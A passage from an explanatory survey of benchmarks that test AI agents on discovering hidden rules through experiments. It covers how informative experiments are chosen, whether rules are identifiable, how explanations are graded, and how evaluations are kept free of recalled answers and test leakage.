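| Three even numbers | Yes, for example 1, 3, 5 | Yes, for example 4, 6, 2 |
| Consecutive even numbers | Yes, for example 1, 3, 5 | No |

Wason's task is the case in the first row, where positive tests always mislead. In the last row, a student who tries only negative tests will never discover the mistake.

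Positive tests are especially useful when the property is rare. Klayman and Ha give the example of an astrophysicist with a hypothesis about which stars have planets. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 stars have planets, and that the hypothesis picks out 10 stars, five of them correctly. Pointing a telescope at a star the hypothesis picks out has a 50% chance of revealing an error. Pointing it at one of the other 990 has about a 0.5% chance, because only five of them have planets.

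Changing the labels in Wason's task can even make positive tests work. In an experiment that Klayman and Ha describe, Tweney and colleagues told participants whether each triple was "DAX" or "MED", instead of whether it followed the rule. Increasing triples were DAX and all others were MED. Participants used even fewer negative tests than usual, but far more of them solved the task. They treated DAX and MED as two rules and tried positive tests of both. A positive test of a MED hypothesis is also a negative test of the matching DAX hypothesis.

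Positive tests therefore vary widely in how informative they are. If an agent suspects that switches two and five control the lamp, raising all ten switches and raising only switches two, five and seven are both positive tests, but the first provides 0 bits of information and the second provides 0.997 bits.

In *Active inference in concept induction*, Nelson and Movellan (2000) measured how informative people's choices of test were. They showed 29 students examples of numbers from 1 to 100 that fit a hidden rule, then let them test one more number. Over the 13 questions, the students' choices gained an average of 0.40 bits of information, compared with 0.75 for the best possible choices, 0.59 for always testing the number most likely to fit the rule (excluding numbers certain to fit), and 0.26 for random choices.

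Many students tested numbers that were almost sure to fit. After seeing 60, 80, 10 and 30, 21 of the 29 tried another multiple of ten. That couldn't distinguish "multiples of ten" from "multiples of five", whereas 15 could have. But this assessment depends on the assumption that the students' beliefs matched a mathematical model of how people judge number rules. On some questions they clearly didn't, so the students' choices may have been better than they look.

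### Whether choice matters when tests are free

An agent that can run tests without penalty may not need to choose them well. It could raise each of the lamp's first nine switches alone, in order. If two of them darken the lamp, they are the pair, and if only one does, its partner is the tenth switch. This plan takes at most nine experiments, while no method can guarantee finding the pair in fewer than six.

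Random experiments can also be informative. If the agent tosses a coin for each switch, its first experiment has an expected gain of 0.98 bits. In Wason's task, three random numbers between 1 and 100 are in increasing order about one time in six, and almost every such triple refutes "add two". A student who chose triples at random would have needed about six on average to discover that "add two" was wrong.

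The lock with 1,024 codes has the opposite problem. Every first attempt yields about 0.01 bits of information, so the agent cannot find a better one by reasoning. Skill in choosing matters between these extremes, when informative experiments are rare but the agent can work out which ones they are.

Lorup measured the value of choosing informative experiments in *Openhagen Worlds* with the comparison described earlier, in which a script uses up the allowed experiments in a fixed order and a reference solver analyses the results. The table compares the solver's success rates in that setup with its success rates when it also chooses the experiments.

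| Task | Fixed order | Solver chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Telling rival mechanisms apart | 98% to 100% | 97% to 100% |
| Finding an insert in a heated plate | 47% to 58% | 92% to 95% |
| Working out a chemical reaction network | 45% to 56% | 91% to 95% |
| Finding which pairs of parts a network can't lose together | 5% to 17% | 100% |
| Finding a rule about number triples | 2% to 28% | 89% to 100% |

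The analysis is equally good in both columns, so the gaps come from the choice of experiments. But an agent can choose well without reacting to each result. In the network task, it can work out a complete plan in advance from a map of the connections.

The results of one language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, are consistent with this. It solved 93% of the easier tasks that it finished, but only 43% of those about number triples. The number-triple tasks also have a large set of possible rules, so some of the failures may come from poor analysis rather than a poor choice of experiments.

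Lorup's comparison measures the value of choosing tests when their number is limited. The number task has only 1,000 triples, so an agent with unlimited tests could try them all and learn how the rule treats each one. In larger worlds this is impractical even without a limit on tests. An agent can build about 10¹⁸ scenes in *Playing ZendoWorld*, and trying them all at a million per second would take more than 30,000 years.

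### Scoring each experiment

The builder of a simulated world knows how it produces results, so a program can score an agent's experiments as well as its conclusions. *BoxingGym* (Gandhi, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this in ten simulated environments based on scientific models. In one, a disease spreads through a population at an unknown rate, and the agent chooses when to count the infected. Whatever the rate, almost nobody is infected at the very beginning and almost everybody is infected much later, so the informative times to count are in between.

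Adding up every possible result and every possible infection rate is usually impractical, so the program estimates the expected gain from random samples:

1. It draws a possible infection rate and simulates the result of the agent's experiment.
2. It calculates how probable that result is under the rate that produced it.
3. It calculates how probable the same result is on average under many other possible rates.
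4. It takes the logarithm of the first probability divided by the second, and averages this over many repetitions.

If every rate makes the result equally probable, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the experiment is uninformative. Gandhi and colleagues point out that the score assumes the program's model of the world is correct. Scientists can rarely assume this about nature, but it is true here because the same model generates the results. The language models they tested, all now well out of date, included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They were poor at both designing experiments and explaining the results, and letting an agent write its own statistical models didn't reliably help.

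### ZendoWorld

*Playing ZendoWorld* provides a newer test of whether agents choose informative experiments. Of its 28 hidden rules, nine are about counts, such as "exactly one blue upright piece", nine involve comparisons or odd and even numbers, and nine involve positions or combine several conditions. The reference solver's language can't express the remaining rule.

The game is a one-player version of Zendo. The agent starts with pictures of two scenes of coloured blocks, wedges and pyramids, one that obeys a hidden rule and one that doesn't. On each turn it designs a new scene of up to seven pieces and predicts whether the scene obeys the rule. It may guess the rule only after a correct prediction, and it receives a counterexample if the guess is wrong. The game ends when the agent finds the rule or reaches the 30-scene limit.

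The researchers built three kinds of agent around vision-language models, which can interpret pictures as well as text. The direct agent shows the model all the pictures and asks what to do. The Bayesian agent keeps 25 hypotheses in plain English, weighs them against the evidence, and picks the scene with the highest expected information gain from ten candidates. The program-search agent has the model name the objects and relations in the pictures, then searches for a short program that fits the labels.

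| Model | Direct | Bayesian | Program search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 36% | 14% | 18% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 34% | 27% | 36% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 8% | 16% | 11% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 9% | 16% | 11% |

The reference solver won 92% of its games. It has a vision model trained on these scenes and was given the language in which the researchers wrote nearly all the rules. Nineteen people played 60 games on six of the rules and won 73%. None of the four models was among the strongest of 2026, and both GPT models ran at a low reasoning setting.

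Errors in interpreting images explain part of the gap. When the agents received exact written descriptions instead of pictures, the direct agent with Terra improved from 34% to 59%, and the program-search agent with Gemma improved from 11% to 56%.

The researchers measured how informative the experiments were in games with written descriptions. For each scene, a program listed the 20 most probable rules that fitted the evidence so far, giving more weight to simpler ones, and calculated how evenly the scene divided them. The reference solver's scenes had an average expected information gain of 0.54 bits, compared with 0.39 for random scenes. With Terra as the model, all three agents built scenes that were less informative on average than random ones. The program-search agent averaged 0.25 bits, and the other two averaged less than 0.2.

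Some agents repeated experiments. With Terra, the Bayesian agent rebuilt a scene it had already seen in 26% of its experiments, which provides 0 bits of information. But the program-search agent repeated scenes in only 3% of its experiments and still performed worse than random, so repetition doesn't fully explain the poor results.

The rules of the game may be partly responsible. An agent earns a guess only by predicting a label correctly, so one that is ready to guess has a reason to build a scene whose label it already knows. The people's predictions were right only 54% of the time, close to chance, as one would expect if they built scenes to learn something, though they may also have predicted badly.

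Low information gain doesn't explain which agents won. With written descriptions and Terra, the direct agent won 59% of its games and the Bayesian agent won 23%, although both chose similarly uninformative scenes. The measure also doesn't account for what an agent believed. A scene that tests an unusual idea scores nothing if that idea isn't among the 20 listed rules.

The Bayesian agent failed even though it explicitly chose the scene with the highest expected gain. It calculated that gain using its own hypotheses and a short list of candidate scenes, and the calculation can't make up for poor hypotheses or poor candidates. *Against theory-motivated experimentation in science*, by Dubova, Moskvichev and Zollman, found a similar problem in 9,060 simulations of groups of scientists. The simulated scientists tried to describe a world of scattered clusters of data. Some chose experiments to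 confirm their theories, some to refute them, some to settle disagreements with colleagues, and some at random.

The scientists who experimented at random formed the most accurate theories. The theory-driven scientists explained their own data better but explained the whole world less well, because their data came from a narrower and simpler part of it. This result probably depends on the set-up. Dubova and colleagues graded theories on a representative sample of the world, which favours scientists who sampled it evenly, and the scientists had no list of hypotheses that included the truth. With such a list, as in the lamp example, a well-chosen experiment is never worse on average than a random one.

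### Changing one thing at a time

Two studies from October 2026 examined the familiar advice to change one thing at a time. In *Evaluating Inquiry Learning in LLM-Based Agents*, Knežević, Neshaei and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 174 hidden equations, each combining three to five variables by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing. An agent chose values for the variables, saw the result and tried to find the equation. Without guidance or worked examples, the models found between 0.6% and 16.1% of the equations.

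The researchers counted an experiment as strategic if it changed exactly one variable. In a sample of runs by three of the models, only 21.63% of unguided experiments were strategic. The researchers then used a method from science teaching, telling the agents to vary one thing at a time and consider what each change had done. They also told the agents whether each proposed equation was right. The share of strategic experiments rose to 91.64%, but the best model found only 24.7% of the equations.

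In another version, the researchers supplied observations that already varied one variable at a time, but this did not consistently help. Compared with runs in which the models chose their own observations, Qwen2.5-32B improved from 4.6% to 10.3%, Llama-3.3-70B stayed at 14.9% and GPT-4o fell from 21.8% to 16.7%. The models also tended to stick to their first ideas. In the worst case, Qwen2.5-32B repeated an earlier hypothesis in 44% of the runs in which it proposed several.

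Changing several variables at once is sometimes more informative than changing one. With A = 2, B = 3 and C = 7, for example, a single observation distinguishes A × B + C (13), A + B × C (23) and (A + B) × C (35). An agent that could list every possible formula might need very few observations, each with all the variables set to unusual values. Varying one at a time helps a reasoner who can't make such a list. The models in this study, all from 2024 or earlier, had no code for making one.

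Chen and colleagues tested current models on the failing production systems described earlier, in which an agent has 15 experiments to find the controls that restore the output. The table shows how often an agent tried a control that acts on the cause and changes nothing else, how often it also moved such controls in the right direction, and how often it ran a combination of settings that fixed the system.

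| Model | Tried a relevant control alone | Also in the helpful direction | Ran a working fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94% | 89% | 50% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91% | 87% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59% | 44% | 39% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 67% | 59% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57% | 54% | 6% |
| Average of all 12 models | 55% | 49% | 20% |

Agents that ran a working fix recommended it 95% of the time, so most failures happened before an agent had run one. Opus often failed to isolate a relevant control or moved it the wrong way, which is an easy mistake when a misleading correlation points that way. The two GPT-6 models usually isolated a relevant control and moved it the right way, but then missed the right dose or a second control. In some systems, two controls work mainly in combination, so trying each alone reveals little. Astra fixed 61% of these systems and Sol fixed 50%, while Opus fixed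 3% of a larger set.

In a companion set of tasks, the question names the effect the agent has to measure. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 96% of the basic questions in this set correctly, but gave both a working fix and a correct explanation for only 2% of the failing systems. This suggests that Gemini can interpret evidence well once it is told what to look for. Astra showed the reverse pattern, scoring 62% on the same questions in the same harness. The companion tasks allow only four turns, so a low score may partly reflect how an agent uses its turns.

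A script that tried random controls and doses fixed 13% of the failing systems, while the script that first ranked the controls by their correlation with the output fixed 51%. Few of the possible combinations work, so an agent has to use evidence to decide which to try. In the drug-discovery testbed with simulated organisms, agents chose decisive experiments only slightly more often than chance.

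More experiments can partly make up for poor choices. When Chen and colleagues doubled the budget from 15 to 30 experiments, the share of systems that Opus both fixed and explained rose by 13 percentage points. Agents normally saw only their latest result and their own notes, although they could run code on the stored data. Showing Astra the whole history also raised its share, from 41% to 56%, without extra experiments.

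## Deciding whether the agent has found the rule

An agent in a simulated world can reach a goal, predict the results of new experiments, or state the hidden rule. A testbed has to grade these separately, because an agent can do one without the others.

An agent can light the ten-switch lamp by raising every switch, yet be unable to predict what lowering one would do. Lorup found a less obvious case in *Openhagen Worlds*, where one task has two nested controllers and the outer one can act on the process only through the inner one. A script that tuned the outer controller as if the inner one worked perfectly met the requirements in 44% to 72% of practice cases on the multi-stage levels. Its assumption was wrong, but a fast inner controller is often close enough to perfect for the tuning to work. Agents in the drug-discovery testbed likewise cured many more organisms than they diagnosed.

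An agent can also predict well without knowing the rule. If a lock opens at only one of 1,024 settings, an agent that always predicts "shut" is correct for about 99.9% of them. A designer can remove this advantage by giving the setting that opens the lock as much weight as all the others combined, which lowers this agent's score to 50%.

Reweighting doesn't help when a wrong rule predicts well. *SysBio-SR* (2026) compares methods for working out the reactions in a biological system from measurements over time. On one system, two methods predicted behavior perfectly, even in conditions outside their training data. But one scored 0.92 and the other 0.43 at identifying the reactions, where 1 means finding every true reaction and no false ones. Similarly, an agent in *Playing ZendoWorld* could label most scenes correctly and still rarely win.

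### Familiar laws and their altered twins

An agent can also find the right law and predict badly with it. *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (Chauhan, 2026) reports examples of both mismatches. Its testbed, Synthetic Universes, pairs worlds that follow familiar laws with twins whose laws differ slightly. In one twin, gravity weakens with distance to the power 2.3 instead of 2. The agent receives a table of observations with neutral variable names and must write an equation that explains them. It can analyse the data with code but can't run its own experiments.

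A program grades each equation in two ways. To test prediction, it uses the equation to continue the recorded motion and to predict another motion from a new starting point. The error has to stay below 10% of a fixed scale. To test whether the agent has recovered the law, it compares the equation with the true one over a fixed range of situations and counts different ways of writing the same formula as equal.

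| Altered world | What Chauhan changed | Passed prediction | Recovered the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | Force grows with stretch to the power 1.3, not 1 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Gravity | Force falls with distance to the power 2.3, not 2 | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Drag | Resistance grows with speed to the power 1.6, not 1 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Pendulum | Extra pull at wide angles | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
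| Two other kinds | Design still under review | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Total | | 8 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

Only two of the 20 trials passed both tests. Six passed only the prediction test and three recovered only the law. The other nine did neither, including two in which the program couldn't read the agent's equation.

A wrong law can pass the prediction test. In one drag trial, the agent's analysis gave an exponent of about 1.54, close to the true 1.6, but the agent chose ordinary drag, with an exponent of 1, because it was simpler. Its predictions were still within the limit. Drag slows everything down, so objects that obey different drag laws can end up moving in much the same way. A wrong law also passed in one pendulum trial, where the agent reported a simple law that works for small swings and the test didn't include swings wide enough to expose the error.

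Orbits have the opposite effect, because errors build up. If a predicted orbit takes 1% too long, the planet's predicted position will be off by about a tenth of an orbit after ten orbits. In one gravity trial, the agent noticed that the planet's closest point to the centre shifted from one orbit to the next, which doesn't happen under the familiar inverse-square law. It used this shift to estimate the exponent at 2.30. Chauhan thinks small errors in other constants may explain why such trials failed the prediction test.

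These results are preliminary. Chauhan had attempted 23 of 60 planned trials, all with one agent, built on Claude Code. Only two of the graded trials were in familiar worlds. The agent passed both tests in each, but two trials are too few to show whether knowledge of the familiar laws misled it in the altered worlds. Chauhan also hadn't finished checking whether the observations contained enough information to reveal the altered laws, so the agent may have failed all five spring trials because it reasoned badly or because the observations were insufficient.

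### Whether any agent could have found the rule

A hidden rule is identifiable if the permitted experiments can tell it apart from every rival. When there are few enough rivals and experiments to list, a designer can check this directly:

1. Simulate every rival rule under every permitted experiment and record the results.
2. Compare the records of every two rivals.
3. If two records are the same, no agent can tell those rivals apart, however well it reasons.

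The lamp lights when its two controlling switches match. A computer can almost instantly simulate all 45 possible pairs at each of the 1,024 switch settings, for a total of 46,080 results. Any two pairs give different results at some setting, so the rule is identifiable.

If a bar joins switches 8 and 9 so that they always move together, only 512 settings are possible. The hypotheses "three and eight" and "three and nine" then give the same result in all of them. The same is true when any of the other seven switches is paired with eight or nine. Of the 45 hypotheses, 16 therefore form eight indistinguishable pairs, and the other 29 are still identifiable.

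If the designer picks the hidden pair at random, an agent that reasons perfectly will find it in those 29 cases and have to guess in the other 16, getting about eight right. Its expected score is 37 out of 45, or 82%. A designer who overlooked the bar might blame the missing 18% on the agent.

The designer can fix this by removing the bar, accepting either member of a pair as correct, or leaving out the hidden rules that the agent can't identify. Lorup does the last of these by filtering out any task whose answer depends on a distinction the allowed experiments can't make.

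Sometimes the missing experiment is of a different kind from those already done. *Position* (2026) gives an example from genetics. When gardeners cross two hybrid pea plants, about 9 in 16 of the offspring have round yellow peas, 3 have round green ones, 3 have wrinkled yellow ones and 1 has wrinkled green ones. Mendel's theory explains this by inherited factors, some of which mask others. A rival theory could be that every pea has a 3/4 chance of being round and a separate 3/4 chance of being yellow. This gives the same proportions, so counting more offspring from the same cross can't distinguish the two theories. Crossing a hybrid with a wrinkled green plant can, because Mendel's theory predicts equal numbers of all four kinds, while the rival still predicts the original proportions.

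### Rules with unknown constants

If a rule contains constants that can take any value, there are too many rivals to simulate. Shetty and Braga-Neto (2026), in *LLM-IDEA*, describe an agent that uses calculus instead. It builds a table with a row for each measurement and a column for each unknown constant:

*S*ᵢⱼ = ∂*f*ᵢ / ∂θⱼ

Here *f*ᵢ is the predicted value of measurement *i*, and θⱼ is constant *j*. Each entry is the rate at which the measurement changes with the constant. If some combination of small changes to the constants leaves every measurement the same, the table has fewer independent columns than there are constants. Except at unusual values of the constants, the measurements then can't determine every constant.

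A drug taken by mouth is a standard example. Its concentration in the blood depends on four constants: how fast the body absorbs the drug, how fast the body removes it, the fraction of the dose absorbed, and the volume through which the drug spreads. The last two affect the concentration only through their ratio, so absorbing 60% of a dose into 30 litres gives the same concentration as absorbing 30% into 15 litres. The table therefore has only three independent columns for the four constants.

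Injecting the drug into a vein helps, because the whole dose then enters the blood. Taking blood samples four times as often doesn't help, and neither does continuing for 72 hours instead of 24. Shetty and Braga-Neto's program selected the injection from a list of options, and pharmacologists already use this method.

The program can also look for a proof that no experiment of the permitted kind will help. An agent that has stopped making progress then knows whether to keep searching, try a better experiment of the same kind, or ask for a different kind. But the table describes only small changes, so it misses a second solution for the drug that is far from the first. Swapping the speeds of absorption and removal, and adjusting the fraction absorbed to match, also leaves every blood reading the same.

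Problems of this kind seem to be uncommon in at least one established collection, ODEBench. Shetty and Braga-Neto checked 62 of its systems of equations and found that the first recording alone was enough to identify the constants in 60. A better starting point made the constants identifiable in one of the other two, but no permitted experiment did so in the last, an electrical circuit.

### An audit of DiscoverPhysics

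Shetty and Braga-Neto also used these methods to check *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a testbed for agents. Its creators built 22 worlds with unusual laws of motion and published 11 of them. An agent has up to 16 rounds to release particles and see where they go. It then submits a written explanation and a program that predicts the particles' motion. To pass, the agent needs a prediction error below 10% and a score of at least 9 out of 10 for its explanation, which a language model grades using a marking scheme written by people.

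Claude Opus 4.7, since overtaken by newer models, passed about 26% of its attempts and passed half of the worlds at least once in five attempts. GPT-5.5 predicted more accurately but passed only 22% of its attempts and 36% of the worlds. Wiemann and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.5 tended to settle on a law early and refine the law's numbers without reconsidering the idea behind it.

For each public world, Shetty and Braga-Neto listed the claims an explanation had to make to earn full marks. They then simulated 65 permitted experiments to see whether an agent could establish each claim.

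| Verdict | Worlds | Accurate predictions with a failed explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The usual experiments are enough | 5 | 5 of 9 |
| Only some permitted experiments are enough | 3 | 14 of 22 |
| No permitted experiment is enough | 2 | 15 of 15 |
| Check unfinished | 1 | 0 of 1 |

Each count in the last column is one model's average over five attempts at one world, and there were thirteen models.

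In the two worlds where no experiment is enough, full marks depended on saying that the force came from a "fractional operator", a generalisation of the equation behind ordinary gravity. An explanation that described the force as a power of distance scored lower. But in this simulator, the two descriptions mean the same thing. A fractional operator with setting α produces a force proportional to

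1 / *r*^(3 − 2α)

where *r* is the distance. With α = 0.5, this is 1/*r*², an inverse-square law. Every particle moves in exactly the same way under either description, so an agent can choose the preferred one only by guessing.

One of these worlds has a more serious error. In its marking scheme, the force falls off more slowly than 1/*r*, the rate for ordinary gravity in two dimensions. The simulator uses 1/*r*², which falls off faster. In an example that Wiemann and colleagues give, the model Qwen3.5-397B correctly reported an inverse-square law, and its predictions were almost perfect. The judge gave the explanation 5 out of 10, partly because it didn't include the slower decline described in the marking scheme.

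No model averaged more than 4.8 out of 10 for its explanations in that world, or more than 7 in the other. If no model passed either world, leaving both out would raise Opus 4.7's success rate over five attempts from 50% (11 of 22 worlds) to 55% (11 of 20). The effect on conclusions about understanding could be larger, because a model that states a correct law in the "wrong" terms looks as though it has fitted the data without understanding them.

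Even so, faulty marking doesn't explain the whole gap between prediction and explanation. In the eight worlds where some permitted experiment is enough to identify the rule, models predicted accurately in 31 cases but failed on explanation in 19 of them. Unidentifiable rules don't account for every low score either. In a world with invisible matter, the agent can identify the rule with the usual experiments, but no model predicted accurately or averaged more than 5.6 for its explanations.

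The difference between 15 of 15 and 5 of 9 would arise by chance only about 1% of the time if the cases were independent. They aren't fully independent, because the same models appear in several worlds. Shetty and Braga-Neto had also seen the published scores before they began, although they recorded their predictions before computing any verdicts. The audit didn't cover the 11 private worlds, which may have similar problems.

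### Recognising the right rule in other words

Even when a rule is identifiable, an agent may state it in words the designer didn't expect. Suppose the agent tests triples of whole numbers from 1 to 10, and the hidden rule is "the sum is odd". The agent correctly answers, "The third number is odd if the first two are both odd or both even, and otherwise it is even."

This sounds like a different rule, but there are only four cases to check.

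| First two numbers | Third number | Is the sum odd? | Does the agent's rule allow it? | Example | Number of triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both odd or both even | Odd | Yes | Yes | 4, 6, 7 | 250 |
| Both odd or both even | Even | No | No | 4, 6, 8 | 250 |
| One odd, one even | Odd | No | No | 4, 5, 7 | 250 |
| One odd, one even | Even | Yes | Yes | 4, 5, 8 | 250 |

The agent's rule and the hidden rule agree on all 1,000 triples, so the agent deserves full marks. A program can confirm this simply by applying both rules to every triple. Lorup grades rules about number triples this way, and grades repairs to faulty programs by running them on every possible input.

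Checking every case is exact, but only within the chosen range. "All three numbers are powers of two" and "all three numbers divide 8" agree on every triple from 1 to 10, because both allow only 1, 2, 4 and 8, but they disagree about 16. If the agent could test numbers only up to 10, it would be unfair to accept one rule and reject the other. Still, anyone using the rule on larger numbers would need to know which was right. Many worlds, including the one in *Playing ZendoWorld*, also have far too many cases to check.

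For formulas, a program can instead try to rewrite both answers in a standard form. Multiplying out (*x* + 1)² gives *x*² + 2*x* + 1, so the two are equal for every *x*, not just for the values somebody tried. But a program may not find the right steps. Shetty and Braga-Neto used a standard algebra program that failed to confirm a textbook identity:

1 × C(*n*, 1) + 2 × C(*n*, 2) + … + *n* × C(*n*, *n*) = *n* × 2ⁿ⁻¹

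Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. For *n* = 3, both sides equal 12. The program reported the identity as unverified, not false, and a grader that treats the two as the same will mark correct answers wrong. A grader that simplifies formulas too much will make the opposite error and accept wrong answers. Shetty and Braga-Neto describe a scoring method that removes all constants before comparing formulas, so it can't check whether an agent found the right constants.

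Another approach is to run the agent's rule and the hidden rule on a set of test cases and accept the agent's rule if the results are close enough. The verdict then depends on the test cases as well as the tolerance. Shetty and Braga-Neto found this in their own testbed, where one part of a force falls with distance to the power 3.5. Their grader accepted 3.4. The exponents that best fitted the grader's test orbits ranged from 2.05 to 2.40, which excludes the true value. Adding test cases in which objects fall straight inwards changed the range to 3.15 to 5.50, which ruled out an exponent of 3 but couldn't distinguish 3.5 from 5.

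A strict tolerance can also reject the right law, as probably happened in the gravity trials of Synthetic Universes. Chauhan plans three extra checks for such cases. The first compares the forces at each point instead of comparing whole paths, so errors can't build up. The second, for orbits and swings, compares features of the motion, such as how often it repeats and how far an orbit's closest point shifts each time. The third keeps the agent's formula but adjusts its constants to fit the original observations before testing it again. If the predictions improve greatly, the agent probably had the right kind of law with slightly wrong constants.

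Designers can check in advance whether prediction accuracy on their test cases will identify the right rule. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) describes a way to do this with a list of candidate models. A program generates data from each candidate, fits all the candidates to those data, and counts how often the best predictor is the one that generated them. If a wrong candidate often predicts best, a high prediction score is poor evidence that an agent has found the rule.

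An explanation in ordinary language needs a different kind of test. In BoxingGym, the collection of ten environments based on scientific models, a second agent reads the explanation and tries to predict results from it. This tests whether the explanation is usable, but it still measures prediction, so an explanation of a wrong rule will pass if that rule makes the same predictions as the true one on the test cases. The second agent may also fill gaps in a vague explanation from its own knowledge, or make arithmetic mistakes when applying a correct one. A designer can detect some of these problems by also testing the second agent with no explanation and with the true rule.

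The remaining option is to have a language model compare the explanation with the hidden rule. This judge can accept a correct explanation that doesn't use the expected terms. For example, one world in *DiscoverPhysics* imitates the expansion of the universe, with an outward push that grows with distance. Opus 4.7 described this push and the attraction that opposes it without naming the expansion, and the judge gave its explanation 10 out of 10.

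The judge in that study was Claude Opus 4.6, so it may have favoured another Claude model. Wiemann and colleagues note that it rated GPT-5.5's explanations above those of Opus 4.7 when agents had only two, four or eight rounds of experiments. This is some evidence against favouritism, though they acknowledge that using several different judges would be better.

More judges would not have helped Qwen, however, because its judge followed a marking scheme that was wrong. A designer can catch that kind of error by submitting the hidden rule itself in several wordings and checking whether each gets full marks. In the world with the inverse-square force, "the force is proportional to 1/*r*²" would have failed.

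## Keeping out recalled answers and shortcuts

An agent can state the hidden rule correctly without having inferred it. It may have read the rule in its training text or followed a routine that finds the answer without reasoning about the evidence. A grader that checks only the answer gives full marks in either case.

### Old laws in new worlds

If a simulated planet obeys Newton's law of gravity, a language model can recall the law from training, even when the masses, distances and speeds are new. It can assume that the force falls with the square of the distance and use a single measurement to find the strength. An agent that had never learned the law would have to measure the force at several distances and look for a pattern. If both submit the same equation, a grader can't tell from their answers which one inferred it. *Gravity-Bench-v1*, in which agents study simulated orbits with a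 limited number of observations, therefore includes some cases whose physics differs from the real world's.

In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much models know before they see any data. They collected 118 problems from published research, each with a formula that scientists use. They gave each model only a description of the input and output variables and asked it for the formula five times. A formula counted as recalled if at least three of the five attempts had the right structure. All fourteen models recalled the same 11 formulas, and 46 were recalled by none. Claude Opus 5.5 recalled the most, with 44.1% of the formulas.

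The researchers then built a simulator for each problem, whose hidden law was a new variant of the published formula. For example, a law about how strongly the ground shakes in an earthquake gained a term for the energy that rock absorbs along the way. Agents started without data and chose their own experiments. They recovered at least the published formula 92% of the time when every model had recalled it earlier, and 61% of the time when no model had. But they recovered the whole altered law only 12% to 13% of the time in either case.

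In an extreme case, all fourteen models recovered the published form of the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how much light a solution absorbs, but none found the full hidden law. A grader that accepted the published form alone would have marked all fourteen correct. GPT-6 recovered more of the altered laws than any other model, with 42% overall and 39% on the problems that no model had recalled, so its success seems to depend little on remembering the formulas.

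A recall test of this kind can miss knowledge, because a model that can't write a formula from a list of variables may still recognise it when given the data.

### Hiding the names or changing the law

The simplest way to prevent recalled answers is to replace words such as "mass" and "distance" with invented names. *PHYSGYM* (Chen, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) measured how much difference this makes. It turned 97 physics problems into simulations, each with a hidden equation, and allowed up to 100 experiments. Each model tried every problem with four levels of background knowledge.

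| What the model was told | Gemini 2.5 Flash | o4-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| The physical situation, what each variable means, and its usual name | 66% | 63% | 23% |
| The meanings and names only | 49% | 41% | 21% |
| The names only | 36% | 32% | 22% |
| Meaningless names such as "var_1" | 31% | 28% | 12% |

These models are now well out of date, but the method is still useful. The equation stays the same from row to row, so any change in a model's score must come from the change in background knowledge, apart from luck. Gemini and o4-mini also ran more experiments when given less background information. In the problems it solved, Gemini averaged about 11 experiments with full information and 21 with meaningless names.

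The drop from the first row to the last reflects more than memory. A full description often lets a physicist derive the equation without experiments, which takes reasoning, but not the kind the testbed is meant to measure. Knowledge could also hurt performance, since models solved some problems when given less information but failed them when given more.

Meaningless names don't rule out recall either. If an output doubles when either of two inputs doubles and falls to a quarter when a third doubles, a model may well recall the law of gravity, whatever the inputs are called. The 97 problems are also fixed, as Chen, Piękos and colleagues acknowledge, so later models may have been trained on them.

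*NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) changes physical laws. In one of its worlds, the gravitational force is *G*′*m*₁*m*₂/*r*^1.5 instead of *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*². The changes keep the units consistent (*Model Discovery Agent*, 2026), so an agent can't reject an altered law just by checking units.

*NewtonBench* has 324 tasks, 27 in each of 12 areas of physics. According to *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026), the 27 combine three levels of equation difficulty, three versions of the law and three kinds of system. In the simplest kind of system, the agent studies the altered law on its own. In the other two, the law is part of a larger system whose other equations are known.

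An agent that recites Newton's law will fail the gravity task, but it can still recall most of the answer. Suppose it guesses that only the exponent has changed. It measures the force, doubles the distance and measures again. Under Newton's law the force would fall by a factor of 4, but here it falls by 2^1.5, or about 2.83, so the exponent is 1.5. The agent has inferred only one number from evidence, not a whole law. Huang and colleagues' added terms are harder to find this way because the agent doesn't know what kind of term is missing.

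Lorup reports that reasoning models scored 70% to 100% on the easiest NewtonBench tasks, but only two scored above 6% on the hardest. The hardest tasks have more complicated equations and systems as well as altered laws, so the drop doesn't show how much memory helped on the easy ones. A better check is to ask for the law without giving any observations, because any success must then come from recall or guesswork. Lorup notes that Zheng and colleagues also did this.

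Altering a law can also mislead agents that rely on what they learned in training, like the one that chose ordinary drag in an altered world although its own analysis had pointed to something else. This can be fair to test, but the result then depends on the agent's willingness to abandon a familiar idea as well as its ability to infer a new one. Once a designer publishes an altered law, later models can also learn it in training.

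### Keeping the test itself private

Recalling the answer to a particular test question is a different problem from knowing a law of physics. An agent can recall an answer even when the rule is invented, if the question and its answer appeared in the training text. A designer can avoid this by generating new questions and never publishing them.

In *Openhagen Worlds*, a program generates each task instance from its family, difficulty level, number and a secret key. Changing the key produces different instances. Lorup uses one key for training, another for practice and a third, which Openhagen never distributes, for the final test. Developers can have their models play 2,208 of the final-test instances through an online service. The service shows the agent what it needs to play and reports whether it succeeded, but doesn't reveal the right answers.

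A developer who can play the same instance repeatedly can learn about its answer even if told only whether each attempt succeeded. In a task with 32 possible answers, 31 different wrong guesses would identify the right one. Reused holdout sets have the same weakness. Limiting repeat attempts would reduce this leakage.

A private key also can't help if the program can generate only a few different instances. The ten-switch lamp has only 45 possible pairs, so a private test of 64 lamps must repeat some. When Lorup compared 3,000 training answers with 64 practice answers at each level, 22 of the 27 families had no repeats. Repeats matter less when the opening view is the same every time, as it is for the lamp, because an agent that has seen all 45 answers still has to find out which one applies.

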